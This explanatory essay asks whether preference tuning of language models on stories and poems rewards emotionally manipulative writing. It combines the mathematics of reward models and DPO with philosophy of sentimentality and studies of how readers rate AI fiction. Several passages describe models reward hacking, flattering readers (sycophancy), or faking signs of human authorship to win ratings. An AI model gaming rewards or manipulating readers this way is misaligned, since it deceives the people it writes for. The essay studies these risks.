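# Does preference tuning on creative writing reward emotionally manipulative craft?

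## How preference tuning works and what counts as manipulative writing

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two texts is better. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text, and it makes the model's output more like what people choose. An expert can look up the answer to a question about tax law, but a short story has no correct answer to check against, so a reader who prefers one story to another is largely reporting how the two felt to read.

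Readers may cry at a novel that spends two hundred pages on a marriage before it breaks, and also at a story that introduces a blameless child in the first paragraph and kills her in the fourth. If a developer records only which one they preferred, training may teach a model the easier method. Critics have long called writing like the second story manipulative. Manipulative craft is technique that bypasses the reader's judgement to produce a feeling, or to keep them reading, when the work hasn't earned that response. Philosophers have argued for decades over what "bypassing" and "earned" mean, but the mechanics of training are more settled.

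### From a choice between two stories to a trained model

Earlier language models learned mostly from human preferences. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift since then towards rewards that a program can verify, such as a correct answer in mathematics or a passed software test, because training can run much longer on them before it goes wrong. A program can't verify fiction in this way. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model uses to check each story, but a rubric rewards only what the developers thought to list. Preferences can reflect qualities that nobody knows how to list, so Baldo and colleagues still train on them for creative writing.

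The process starts with a prompt, such as a request for a story about a woman clearing out her late mother's house. A model writes two versions. In story A, she finds an unsent letter in which her mother forgives her for everything. In story B, she finds a shopping list and, without quite deciding to, goes out and buys what is on it. A reader picks one. The dataset records the prompt and which story was preferred and which rejected, along with their text, but in its standard form it doesn't record the reason for the choice.

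Developers then fit a reward model, which gives any story a single number standing in for human approval. The usual link between those numbers and the readers' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each story a 50% chance of being preferred. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the readers' choices as probable as possible.

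Suppose the reward model gives story A a score of 2.0 and story B a score of 1.0. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 in 100 readers will prefer A. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the story the reader chose. If she chose A, the error is 0.31, and the update widens the gap a little. If she chose B, the error is 1.31, and a stronger update narrows the gap. Adding ten points to both scores wouldn't affect the prediction or the error, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

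The next stage is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes several stories for the same prompt, and the reward model scores each one. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the training signal for each story is its advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. Four stories with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 average 1.0, so their advantages are +1.0, 0, −0.4 and −0.6. The update makes the top story more likely and the bottom two less likely. The original version also divides by the spread of the scores, but Baldo and colleagues leave out that step. They drew sixteen stories for each prompt. No human reads the stories at this stage, so the policy is trained toward the reward model's estimate of what readers would have said.

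Left alone, this loop can carry the policy a long way from normal prose, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drift. The policy then maximizes

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

where the divergence, named after Kullback and Leibler, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved and β sets how much that movement costs. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form. Its odds of writing A rather than B equal the starting model's odds multiplied by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β).

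If the starting model was equally likely to write the letter or the shopping list, then with β at 1 the trained policy favours the letter by e to 1, or 73% to 27%, exactly the split among readers. With β at 0.2, it favours the letter by e⁵ to 1, about 148 to 1, so more than 99 stories in 100 end with the letter, though only 73 readers in 100 prefer it. The difference comes from the value of β, which an engineer chose, and not from any change in the readers.

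Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2023, runs that last result backwards. If the best policy's odds depend on the reward gap, then the reward gap can be computed from the policy's odds, and DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of r(A) − r(B):

β × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]

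In this expression, π is the probability that the policy gives to a story, and π₀ is the probability under the starting model. Training on the pairs raises the probability of the preferred story and lowers that of the rejected one, each relative to the starting model, and β already accounts for the drift penalty. DPO is simpler to run than reinforcement learning, but it uses the same choices, so it gets no more information about why readers made them.

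### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Manipulation falls somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most definitions by whether they treat manipulation as trickery, pressure or bypassing reason, and finds that each kind misses some clear cases.

The best-known version of the bypassing idea comes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware. This definition covers subliminal cues and framing effects but not nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss. It is also too broad for fiction, since most readers never notice how sentence rhythm or the order of scenes affects them, and few would call rhythm manipulative. Loosening the definition to cover every non-rational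 influence would make it broader still, because it would then include dressing well for a job interview and most literature.

Trickery accounts define manipulation as getting someone to think or feel something faulty. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions all have standards to meet, such as that a belief should be true and an emotion should suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him suspicions that the facts do not support. This account comes closest to the literary complaint that a story makes readers grieve harder, or more simply, than anything in it warrants. It leaves out forms of influence such as emotional blackmail and the charm offensive, which can work without fooling anyone.

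On the pressure view, a manipulator penalizes refusal, but too mildly for it to count as coercion. For example, a friend sulks, or a doctor makes it plain that he will be upset. Stories offer few ways to penalize a reader. The nearest equivalent is the cliffhanger, which withholds a resolution at a stopping point to keep the reader going. Readers who stop there are left with the discomfort of not knowing.

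Fischer and Illies (2018), in *Modulated feelings*, define manipulation more broadly, as changing how emotionally attractive an option is while leaving the target free to refuse it. Their main example is a piece of storytelling. In 1990, before the First Gulf War, a sobbing young woman told an informal congressional hearing that Iraqi soldiers had taken the incubators from a Kuwaiti hospital and left the babies to die on the floor. She was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador, she had never worked at the hospital, and the story had been invented for a public relations campaign. Fischer and Illies argue that the manipulation lay in the staging, which was designed to arouse compassion, rather than in the lie. They also hold that manipulation need not be hidden or harmful, and that a canteen manipulates its customers when it makes its healthy dishes look irresistible.

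By that standard, nearly every effective story manipulates. The account helps describe the mechanism, but it can't identify a fault in a piece of writing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists playing on the emotions in drama, along with misdirection in games, among the forms of manipulation that may not be wrong. People who buy a theatre ticket have agreed to let the play influence their emotions, so a critic of a particular play has to show that it did something outside that agreement.

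A policy under training may have no intentions toward its readers, which raises the question of whether its writing can be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out variations of a website and keeps whichever ones increase some target behaviour. Such an algorithm could settle on features that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them deliberately. Preference tuning works the same way, with stories in place of page layouts and approval as the target. Some philosophers would not use the word "manipulation" where nobody intended it, but Michael Klenk would. He defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them any reason to respond as they do. Rewarding approval regardless of how a story won it comes very close to that definition. The question of blame can stay open, because a reader can recognize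 an unearned emotional effect on the page without knowing who, if anyone, intended it.

### Sentimentality and its defenders

Sentimentality is emotion that is out of proportion to its object or simplifies it, usually for the comfort of feeling it. The case against it often starts with Oscar Wilde, who wrote from prison that a sentimentalist wants the luxury of an emotion without paying for it. The philosopher Michael Tanner developed this remark into a theory that sentimental feelings are "unearned" because the person comes by them too easily. Schroeder (2019), in *Sentimentality as an Aesthetic Flaw*, points out that good fiction also provides emotions easily. Readers can experience ruin and bereavement without suffering either, which is much of fiction's appeal. If "unearned" meant that the reader had suffered nothing for the emotion, all moving fiction would be sentimental, so the word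 has to mean that the work hasn't done enough to justify the feeling.

Anthony Savile argued that the fault in sentimentality is self-deception. A sentimental person idealizes something because the idealized version is gratifying or reassuring, as when someone exaggerates a child's innocence in order to feel tender, and to feel like a tender person. Mary Midgley agreed that sentimentality misrepresents the world to indulge feeling, and feared that it leaves people less able to deal with the world as it is. Midgley (1979), in *Brutality and Sentimentality*, argues that whether a feeling is sentimental depends on the motives and reasons behind it, not on its object, so concern for animals is not suspect merely because it is for animals. She found the same fault in hard-boiled writing that lets readers feel pleasingly tough, and First Things' *What's Wrong with Kitsch* reports that she extended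 the comparison to thrillers, which also distort reality and manipulate emotion. A search for manipulative craft that checked only for tearful writing would therefore miss many other cases.

Schroeder thinks these moral charges are overblown. Adults who read about angelic children do not expect real children to be like them, and a person may love romantic comedies because life is messier. He still objects to sentimentality, but on aesthetic grounds. The sentimentalist seeks out easy cases, with pure victims and obvious villains, and the resulting fiction bores anyone who wants more complicated characters.

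*In Defense of Sentimentality* (Solomon, 1990) offers the boldest defence, treating sentimentality as just an appeal to tender feelings, which it finds unobjectionable. Solomon argues that contempt for sentimentality is really discomfort with emotion and that tender feelings prepare people to act well, though he grants that they can be manipulated and abused. *Sentiment and Sentimentality* (Kieran, 2016) adds that intense emotion is not necessarily excessive, since overwhelming grief at the death of a child is proportionate. Kieran also suggests that good sentimental art lets the audience see that it is idealizing its subject. Austen's novels and Chaplin's films do this when they idealize love, unlike Barbara Cartland's romances.

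Writing can be sentimental without being manipulative. Jamieson (2024), in *Moral Attention and Bad Sentimentality*, separates criticisms about how a work treats its audience, such as manipulation and deception, from those about how an artist treats the subject, such as misrepresentation and self-indulgence. A poet who idealizes her childhood village may not be trying to manipulate anyone. Jamieson also cites Milan Kundera's remark that kitsch produces two tears, one at the sight of children running on the grass and another at how nice it is to be moved by them. The second tear is a kind of flattery, which is praise or agreement given because it pleases and not because it is deserved. AI researchers call the wider habit sycophancy. A story can flatter readers without complimenting them, by letting them admire their own sensitivity, and they may well credit the story for that feeling.

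### Three tests and some hard cases

These disputes suggest three tests for a piece of writing: whether the work justifies the emotion it evokes, whether the reader would endorse the technique if someone pointed it out, and whose purpose the technique serves.

*Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* (Elkins, 2026) describes an earned plot turn as one that feels surprising when it comes and inevitable afterwards. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy's letter shocks Elizabeth Bennet, but Austen has already shown Wickham being evasive. A similar test works for feeling. If any other dying child would move readers as much as the one in the story, the story is relying mostly on what readers already feel about dying children. The test should wait until the end of the work, because a writer may leave a feeling unearned on purpose. The blog Aesthetics for Birds describes a beer advertisement that imitates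 the solemn glamour of perfume commercials until the handsome model turns round with a fish on his head, and the joke depends on the awe being unearned.

The test is whether readers who know how a scene works mind its effect on them. This kind of endorsement is easy to confuse with immunity to the effect. In *A Sentimental Journey*, Jarratt writes about resisting a work, which means noticing the response it is meant to produce and declining to give it. But people cannot always decline. Fischer and Illies quote Anne Barnhill's observation that a person can know someone is making her feel guilty and still feel guilty. Readers may likewise still cry after learning how a scene works, so their tears prove little about whether they endorse its effect.

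Purpose is the weakest of the three on its own, because most professional writing serves both the reader and the seller. It works better to ask whether the writer would still use the device if only the reader's interests mattered.

The death of Little Nell is the standard example of a sentimental deathbed. Dickens published *The Old Curiosity Shop* in weekly parts in 1840 and 1841. Its heroine, a faultless orphan of nearly fourteen, leads her grandfather out of misery, weakens on the journey and dies before her friends can reach her. Wilde reportedly joked that only someone with a heart of stone could read the scene without laughing. *Introduction* (Bown, 2007), an essay on crying over Nell, lists the charges against such writing: the feeling is excessive and predictable, it idealizes and sanitizes, and it comes too easily.

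The results of the tests are less clear here. Readers spend months with Nell, which earns some of the grief, but her perfection leaves them nothing to weigh. As for Dickens's purpose, Carney's *Introduction* reports the Dickens scholar Fred Kaplan's view that such characters were never meant to be realistic. Dickens used them to strengthen his readers' moral sentiments through grief, and many of those readers would presumably have endorsed the plan. Genre matters too. Schroeder accepts the equally idealized Cratchits because *A Christmas Carol* is a fairy tale. He judges Nell sentimental by the present standards of the realist novel, but allows that Victorians may have had other standards. "Sentimental" seems a fair description of the scene for a modern reader, but "manipulative" is much harder to support. Any readers a developer recruits will also judge by the standards of their own period.

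The same novel also illustrates the cliffhanger. New York readers reputedly stormed the wharf when the ship carrying the last instalment came in. A serial has to stop somewhere, and stopping at a moment of real danger is fair because the story later justifies the suspense. Ending a chapter on a creaking door is a cheat if the next chapter reveals a cat, because the story never contained the danger that readers were worrying about. Both kinds of ending sell the next instalment, so the purpose test hardly separates them. The endorsement test works better, because many people read serials for the pleasure of waiting, but few of them would thank the author for the suspense once they knew about the cat. However, readers find out about the cat only by reading on, so someone who rates a single chapter has to judge the suspense before learning whether the danger was real.

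The text alone settles little about whether a work is manipulative, because the same work can be used for different purposes. Jarratt discusses the film *Steel Magnolias*, in which Shelby, a beautiful children's nurse and devoted young mother, falls into a diabetic coma and dies. The camera shows no bedsores or greasy hair. Jarratt argues that the effect depends on Shelby's perfection, as though the death of a better-looking person were a greater loss, when "mean and ugly people fall into diabetic comas too." She thinks viewers should resist at least some films of this kind because they mislead. Still, a woman who puts the film on because she wants a good cry knows what it will do and is using it for her own purpose, so she is not its victim, even though the film is sentimental. If a charity plays the same scene to a hall of donors just before the collection, its use of the scene starts to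 look manipulative.

### Why one rating cannot separate earned from unearned feeling

The formula for fitting a reward model doesn't include any of these distinctions. Suppose, as a simplification, that the score of each story about the mother's house is the sum of an earned part and an unearned part. The shopping list's 1.0 might be 0.9 earned and 0.1 unearned, while the letter's 2.0 might be 0.5 earned and 1.5 unearned. Or the letter might be the better story, with 1.9 earned and 0.1 unearned. In both cases the gap is 1.0, and the formula predicts that 73 readers in 100 will choose the letter. Data from a million more readers would make the 73% more precise but wouldn't show which case is true.

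Having many different stories helps only to a limited extent. Across thousands of pairs, a reward model can learn that letters from the dead and carefully planted details both tend to win, and it can credit each separately. But readers' choices don't show that one is an easy trick and the other an achievement. That information would have to come from another source, such as asking readers again a week later or after someone has explained the technique.

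This problem is separate from reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score through features that do not improve the text and may make it worse. A reward model that predicted readers' choices perfectly would leave a policy no gap between score and approval to exploit, but it would still reward manipulative stories that readers approved of.

We have serious reason to doubt that readers would approve of emotional manipulation. Jarratt points out that many people respond to sentimental work with amusement or disdain, and a reader who senses that a story is trying to manipulate her emotions may mark it down. If most raters react this way, preference tuning should discourage crude sentiment. But raters can penalize only what they notice, so training would remove the clumsy appeals and leave the ones raters missed, which are closer to the hidden influence that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum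 describe.

Preference tuning may also favor unearned effects because they are easier to produce. Elkins argues that language models struggle with earned effects because they write in sequence, and a turn that is both surprising and inevitable needs coordination across a whole narrative. An unearned effect, such as a forgiving letter, can fit in one paragraph. If both kinds of effect bring similar rewards and the unearned kind is far easier to produce, reinforcement learning will probably find it first. This is an inference from how the method works, and it would not apply to a model that plans well enough.

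Sentimentality, cliffhangers and flattery could all show up in a tuned model's writing, and each can be manipulative or innocent under the tests. Sentimentality is innocent when the reader has asked for it or the genre calls for it, and manipulative when the story uses it instead of giving the reader reasons to care. Whether a cliffhanger is manipulative depends on whether the story resolves the suspense. Flattery is harmless in a birthday poem, where everyone knows the convention, but much less so when a writer asks for an honest opinion of her draft and gets praise that makes her want to come back.

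Homogenization, the loss of variety across many outputs, matters here as evidence of what training rewarded, though sameness itself manipulates nobody. Most readers of a single story could not detect it, and it also has innocent causes, such as raters liking what is familiar. Baldo and colleagues give the example of "Okay", which is harmless at the start of one reply but a problem at the start of most replies. Similarly, a forgiving letter is an unremarkable way to end one story. If the same letter appears in story after story, whatever the prompt, it is unlikely to have suited them all, and the likelier explanation is that training rewarded it as an emotional device.

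## What readers reward when they rate stories and poems

Experiments can test whether readers would choose the forgiving letter over the shopping list. Most of the closest experiments compare fiction by a language model with fiction by a person. The models had usually already gone through preference tuning, so if readers prefer the AI text, that is some evidence that they like the style tuning produces. The evidence is indirect because a human story and an AI story differ in many ways, whereas a developer's raters usually compare two outputs from a model.

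### Short stories by ChatGPT

*Bot or Not* (Sears and Weisberg, 2026) compared three short stories by human authors with three that ChatGPT wrote on similar themes. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, each of the 1,682 adult participants read one story and rated its quality and how engaging and absorbing it was. The researchers told some readers that a person had written the story and others that an AI had, and these labels were often false.

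Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than human-written ones, and that labeling a story as human-written raised ratings by about another 3%. The highest ratings therefore went to ChatGPT's stories when readers thought a person had written them. But with only three stories from each source, one unusually good or dull story could account for much of the gap, and recruiting more readers wouldn't fix that.

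The study's design can't isolate why readers preferred the texts they did. Il Foglio lists ease of understanding among the findings, but Holloway, in *News Summary*, says much of the talk about readers preferring clarity to nuance is speculation. Cameron Jones, a psychologist who had no part in the study, suggested that models learn to resemble an average, accommodating person who offends nobody. If he is right, readers were rewarding blandness rather than emotional manipulation.

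Other studies don't all agree. In 2024, Haoran Chu and a colleague found that ChatGPT's stories engaged readers less than human-written ones did, although the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) described the AI stories as nearly as good. The models improved between the two studies, but the stories also changed, so we can't attribute the later result to better models alone.

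The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran an informal test on his blog with eight stories of about 350 words each, some by award-winning authors and some by AI. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories over one by my favorite author in a blind test* reports that 964 voters gave the AI stories higher ratings on average. The voters were volunteers, so their ratings are weak evidence about readers in general. But many were presumably fantasy fans, so inexperience with the genre is unlikely to explain their preference.

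The length of the texts also matters, because an earned plot turn of the kind Elkins describes takes preparation, and 350 words leave little room for it. Ratings of very short fiction mostly measure immediate effects, which may put human writers at a disadvantage if they are better at longer forms.

### Experts against general readers

Expert and general readers reached very different verdicts on the same kind of material. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, recruited writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American graduate degree in creative writing. They asked these writers for excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Annie Ernaux, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same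 instructions.

Readers then compared two unlabelled excerpts, one human and one AI, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. Twenty-eight readers were MFA-trained writers, who never judged their own excerpts. The other 516 were college-educated people recruited through the site Prolific. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

The results come as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The ratio here divides the odds that a reader picks the AI excerpt by the odds that she picks the human one. Since one excerpt's win is the other's loss, if readers pick the AI excerpt with probability p, then

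odds ratio = [p/(1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p)/p] = [p/(1 − p)]²

When judging writing quality, general readers picked the AI excerpt over the human one about 57% of the time, and experts did so about 27% of the time. These percentages come from ratios of 1.82 for general readers and 0.13 for experts, where 1 means an even split. The square root of each ratio is the number of times readers picked the AI excerpt for every time they picked the human one, which is about 1.35 for general readers.

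| Readers | How the AI produced its excerpt | Odds ratio for writing quality | Share choosing the AI excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Prompting | 0.13 | 27% |
| General | Prompting | 1.82 | 57% |
| MFA-trained | Fine-tuning on the author's books | 1.87 | 58% |
| General | Fine-tuning on the author's books | 5.42 | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the experts as having "six- to eight-fold preferences" for human text, but in head-to-head choices between prompted AI and a person, the experts favoured the human excerpt on quality by a little under three to one, which is still a strong preference. General readers leaned towards the AI excerpts on quality but split almost evenly on which were truer to the author's style.

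Training can turn a 57% lean into a much stronger one. In the earlier example, setting the drift penalty β at 0.2 raised the odds to the fifth power. Odds of 1.35 to 1 would become about 4.5 to 1, so a policy that was equally likely to write two kinds of story before training would write the favoured kind about 82% of the time afterward.

General readers also disagreed with one another. Kappa measures agreement between raters and is 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the quality of prompted text, kappa was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the general readers. If each option wins about half the time, those values mean two experts agree on about 70% of pairs and two general readers on about 54%.

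Chakrabarty and colleagues expected this, since general readers have diverse tastes, but they argue that the overall lean towards AI text is more than noise. Readers can differ in taste and still share a slight lean. A reward model that gives each text a single score can't represent their differences, so it would learn the shared lean. That may be part of how a model comes to write like Jones's average, accommodating person.

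The choice of raters matters because adding a few experts to a pool of general readers has little effect on the average. Based on the percentages above, the AI excerpt would still win about 54% of the time with nine general readers for every expert. Developers who need many judgements can also use Reddit votes, while some researchers have instead turned experts' edits into a reward.

### What changed the experts' minds

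The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (continued its training) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, separately for each author. The experts now chose the AI excerpt 58% of the time for quality and 74% for style. General readers chose it 70% of the time for quality and 80% for style.

Results from an AI detector called Pangram help explain the reversal. It identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI text but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the higher an excerpt's Pangram score for likely AI text, the less the experts liked it. An excerpt at the top of the scale had about one-sixth the odds of being chosen for style as one at the bottom. Measurable features of style, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for 16.4% of this effect. After fine-tuning, they accounted for 1.3%, which was not statistically significant.

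The experts were reacting partly to clichés, but the style measures didn't account for about five-sixths of the penalty. Sentimentality, flat characters or a monotonous rhythm could each explain part of the remainder, but the analysis doesn't separate them.

General readers did not mark down detectable text in either condition, which fits the worry that raters penalize only what they notice. But these readers seem to have tolerated clichés rather than wanted them, because the AI's share of votes rose from 57% to 70% when it wrote fewer of them.

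That rise is some of the best evidence against the idea that lay readers reward easy effects. The fine-tuned model imitated Ernaux and Robinson, and general readers liked the imitations more than the model's usual style. The comparison is imperfect because the prompted excerpts came from three models and covered 50 authors, and fine-tuning changed far more than the clichés. Still, it suggests that readers who pick a preference-tuned model's prose over a competent human's may like something else better if offered it.

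### Poems and the appeal of being understood

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) asked people without expertise in poetry to tell poems by GPT-3.5 from poems by famous poets. Participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Readers rated the AI poems higher than the famous poets' work, including for beauty and rhythm.

Porter and Machery suggested that non-experts prefer AI poems because they are more accessible and communicate emotions, ideas and themes more directly. A famous poem may need several readings, which someone rating a series of poems for a study is unlikely to give it. If that explanation is right, the ratings partly measure how much readers get from a poem in one quick reading.

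A later experiment used a closer comparison. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) cut Czech poems at a natural break, asked GPT-4.5 to write the next stanza, and paired it with the poet's own. The 16 pairs came from contemporary poetry and nonsense verse, and no participant saw both stanzas in a pair. The 126 readers, mostly students and the researchers' acquaintances, guessed the author correctly 45.8% of the time. On average, they rated the AI stanzas as highly as the human ones or higher.

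Two of the continuations show how accessibility and sentimentality can occur together. In "The Jellyfish Museum", a free-verse poem by the Czech-Ukrainian poet Marie Iljašenko, two old acquaintances meet among tanks of glowing jellyfish. The dead jellyfish may allude to a war memorial outside. GPT-4.5 continued the poem in simple rhyme and focused on the meeting, with time stopping as one looks into the other's eyes. The second poem is a mock prayer in invented words. The model's continuation drops the prayer and includes real Slovak words for pain and a wounded heart.

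In both cases the model replaced something strange with a familiar feeling. Marklová and colleagues compare the jellyfish stanza to clichéd romantic poetry, but they chose these examples to illustrate the material, and their averages don't show that readers liked the more sentimental stanzas best. They also left the model's output unedited because they wanted the kind of verse people produce with minimal effort.

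### Liking a text and believing that a person wrote it

Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Both groups of poetry readers scored slightly below that. The two Villanova experiments on authorship had 905 participants in total, and readers identified the human story 39% of the time in one and 52% in the other. A score as far below chance as 39% suggests that readers noticed a real difference between the stories but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

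Porter and Machery proposed that people take their enjoyment of a poem as a sign that a human wrote it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested this link on a much larger scale, first with pictures. In 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them by AI, and asked its readers which ones a human had made. The 9,152 people who also named a favourite were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. That figure adjusts for differences between people and between pictures, and the link was positive for all 50 pictures.

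Chen and colleagues then reanalysed data from 230 of Porter and Machery's readers, who had rated ten poems on a seven-point scale before guessing whether a human or an AI wrote each one. For each extra point they gave a poem, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to credit it to a human, whether or not a human had written it. So if readers like the AI's work better, they will tend to attribute it to a person, and their accuracy will drop below 50%.

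Suspecting that a human wrote a poem may make readers enjoy it more, or it may result from their enjoyment. Chen and colleagues add that something else, such as a sense of intention in the work, could increase both, and that readers may want their answers to be consistent. Porter and Machery asked for ratings first, which keeps a stated guess about authorship from affecting the rating, but an unstated guess could still affect it.

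Explicit authorship labels give cleaner evidence that beliefs about who wrote a text affect enjoyment. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes sixteen experiments, with 27,491 participants, in which people rated the same ChatGPT poems and stories lower when they thought an AI had written them. The lower ratings persisted in first-person and third-person narration, across different emotional tones, and whether stories were about people, animals or aliens. Justin Berg, a co-author, said in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* that nothing the team tried reliably reduced the effect. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) earlier found that an AI label made readers less absorbed in a story set in the present day, with a smaller effect for science fiction.

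Much of this penalty should cancel out in preference tuning, because raters who know that a model wrote both stories may mark both down equally, and only the difference counts. But if one story seems more human, raters might favour it partly for that reason, and training would then reward signs of a human author along with good writing.

Some of those signs are easy to fake. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as evidence that a human had written a personal profile. A model that learned to exploit this could routinely write narrators who mourn a grandmother. No one has shown that story raters respond this way, but if they did, the technique would clearly be manipulative, because the reader's warmth would depend on the false belief that a person was confiding in her.

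Labels may also affect what people report more than what they do. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 participants a short story labeled as written by a human or by AI, then measured how much money and work they would give to finish reading it. The AI label lowered their assessments of the story but didn't change how long they read or how much they would give to continue. Ratings and the decision to read on are therefore separate measures, and a good cliffhanger could make people want to continue without improving their rating of the story.

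### Do readers reward sentimentality?

Even if tuned models write sentimental fiction and readers rate it highly, this doesn't show that readers are rewarding the sentiment. They could be responding to any other feature of AI fiction, such as its correct grammar. Testing whether sentiment raises ratings requires a study that changes, or at least measures, a text's emotional tone and relates it to readers' responses.

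In 2023, Rachel Son and colleagues came close to testing whether readers reward warmth. They had ChatGPT write a 1,000-word story, then made a second version with the same plot and added metaphors, similes and vivid imagery to give it a warmer tone, as the University of Florida's *AI- or Human-Written Scripts?* describes. The two versions produced no difference in understanding, focus or emotional engagement among 260 American adults, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Do people like scripts written by humans or AI better*.

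A study of one story with 260 readers could easily miss a modest effect. The researchers changed the imagery along with the tone, and warmth isn't necessarily sentimental. Even so, their readers did not respond to the most obvious way of making a story more touching.

Appel, Malecki and colleagues measured emotion in stories that already existed. The AI stories contained more positive emotion than the human ones, but the 380 readers felt less transported by them, meaning less absorbed in their events, images and feelings. The AI stories' lower use of personal pronouns helped explain the difference. Words such as "she" and "my" keep a reader's attention on particular people, so this result suggests that readers want someone to care about more than they want cheerful language. But a story can be sentimental without being cheerful. Nell's death, for example, contains very little positive emotion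 until the mourners start describing her goodness.

Happy endings may also help explain the ratings of complete stories, as in the Villanova study, but they can't explain the whole pattern. Chakrabarty and colleagues quote the novelist Vauhini Vara, who finds ChatGPT's voice upbeat and says that great endings aren't upbeat. But general readers in that study favoured the AI after reading excerpts of 450 words or less, and the Czech readers rated single stanzas, so neither group had much of an ending to reward.

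Accessibility has better support, because it could apply to poems as well as stories. AI fiction also seems to have features that make it accessible. 404 Media's *AI fiction is easy to detect because its stupid and bad* reports an analysis of more than 50,000 AI stories that found over-explained themes and tidy, single-thread plots, while human stories moved around more in time and left their characters' choices more morally ambiguous. However, the analysis compared how the stories were built and did not measure whether readers liked them.

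Psychologists have a related explanation called processing fluency, which is that people tend to experience ease of reading as liking without noticing the source of the feeling. Its difference from accessibility matters for manipulation. A reader who values a poem because she understood it has a reason she could give and defend, while someone who likes it only because its short, familiar sentences are easy to read hasn't noticed what she is responding to and might approve of the poem less if she did. Familiar genres could make readers like a work more in either way, by telling them what to expect or by making the text feel comfortable.

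These explanations make different predictions, but none of the experiments separates them. Doing so would take at least four versions of one story. In two, the mother's forgiveness would be complete, though nothing she did in life had earned it. In the other two, it would be partial and grudging. One version of each pair would be in plain, direct prose and the other in prose that took more effort to read. If readers chose the plain prose whatever the mother wrote, accessibility would be the better explanation. If they chose complete forgiveness even in the harder prose, sentimentality would have some support.

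### Popular taste without manipulation

Even if most readers prefer simpler stories than experts do, that alone wouldn't mean they are being manipulated. A reader who picks the plainer poem is likely to stand by her choice after learning that its plainness won her over, so plainness passes the endorsement test. Clear writing can also help her judge whether a feeling is justified, because she can see what the poem is meant to make her feel and why, which can be harder with obscure writing.

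The experts are not a neutral standard either. MFA programmes teach writers to avoid cliché and overt sentiment, and Solomon would say that this training includes some discomfort with tender feelings. The 28 experts in Chakrabarty's study agreed with one another more than the general readers did, but that might be because they had similar teachers. Literary experience also doesn't guarantee that readers will recognize AI writing. Participants in the Villanova study who reported more expertise in fiction were no better at recognizing ChatGPT's stories, and a background in poetry made no difference to the Czech readers' guesses.

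This defence works well for clarity but less well for simplified emotion, because a simple feeling is also easier to understand. The stanza about time stopping between two people is more accessible than the one about dead jellyfish partly because it contains less to think about. Readers who chose it for clarity would look the same in the data as readers who chose it for an easy romantic feeling.

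Experts may be most useful here because they have read so much. Someone who reads a story with a dead mother's forgiving letter for the first time can reasonably be moved by it, but a person who has read fifty such letters in writing workshops knows that it would fit almost any dead mother. General readers can benefit from that knowledge without sharing the expert's taste, because a tuned model that gives the same letter to everyone who asks for a story will soon make it familiar to them too.

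## What reward models learn about stories

A reward model for stories can learn only from the comparisons it is trained on. In the public datasets, these comparisons come from forum votes, paid annotators and the judgments of other language models.

### How Reddit votes become labels

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum with 18.9 million subscribers where people post story ideas and others reply with stories. Readers upvote the stories they like. When two stories answer the same prompt, *LitBench* labels the one with more upvotes as preferred.

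Raw vote counts would make poor labels, because a story posted early has longer to collect votes. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the winner was posted after the loser. They dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs whose vote gap was less than 25% of the winner's total, so a story needed at least 14 upvotes to beat one with 10.

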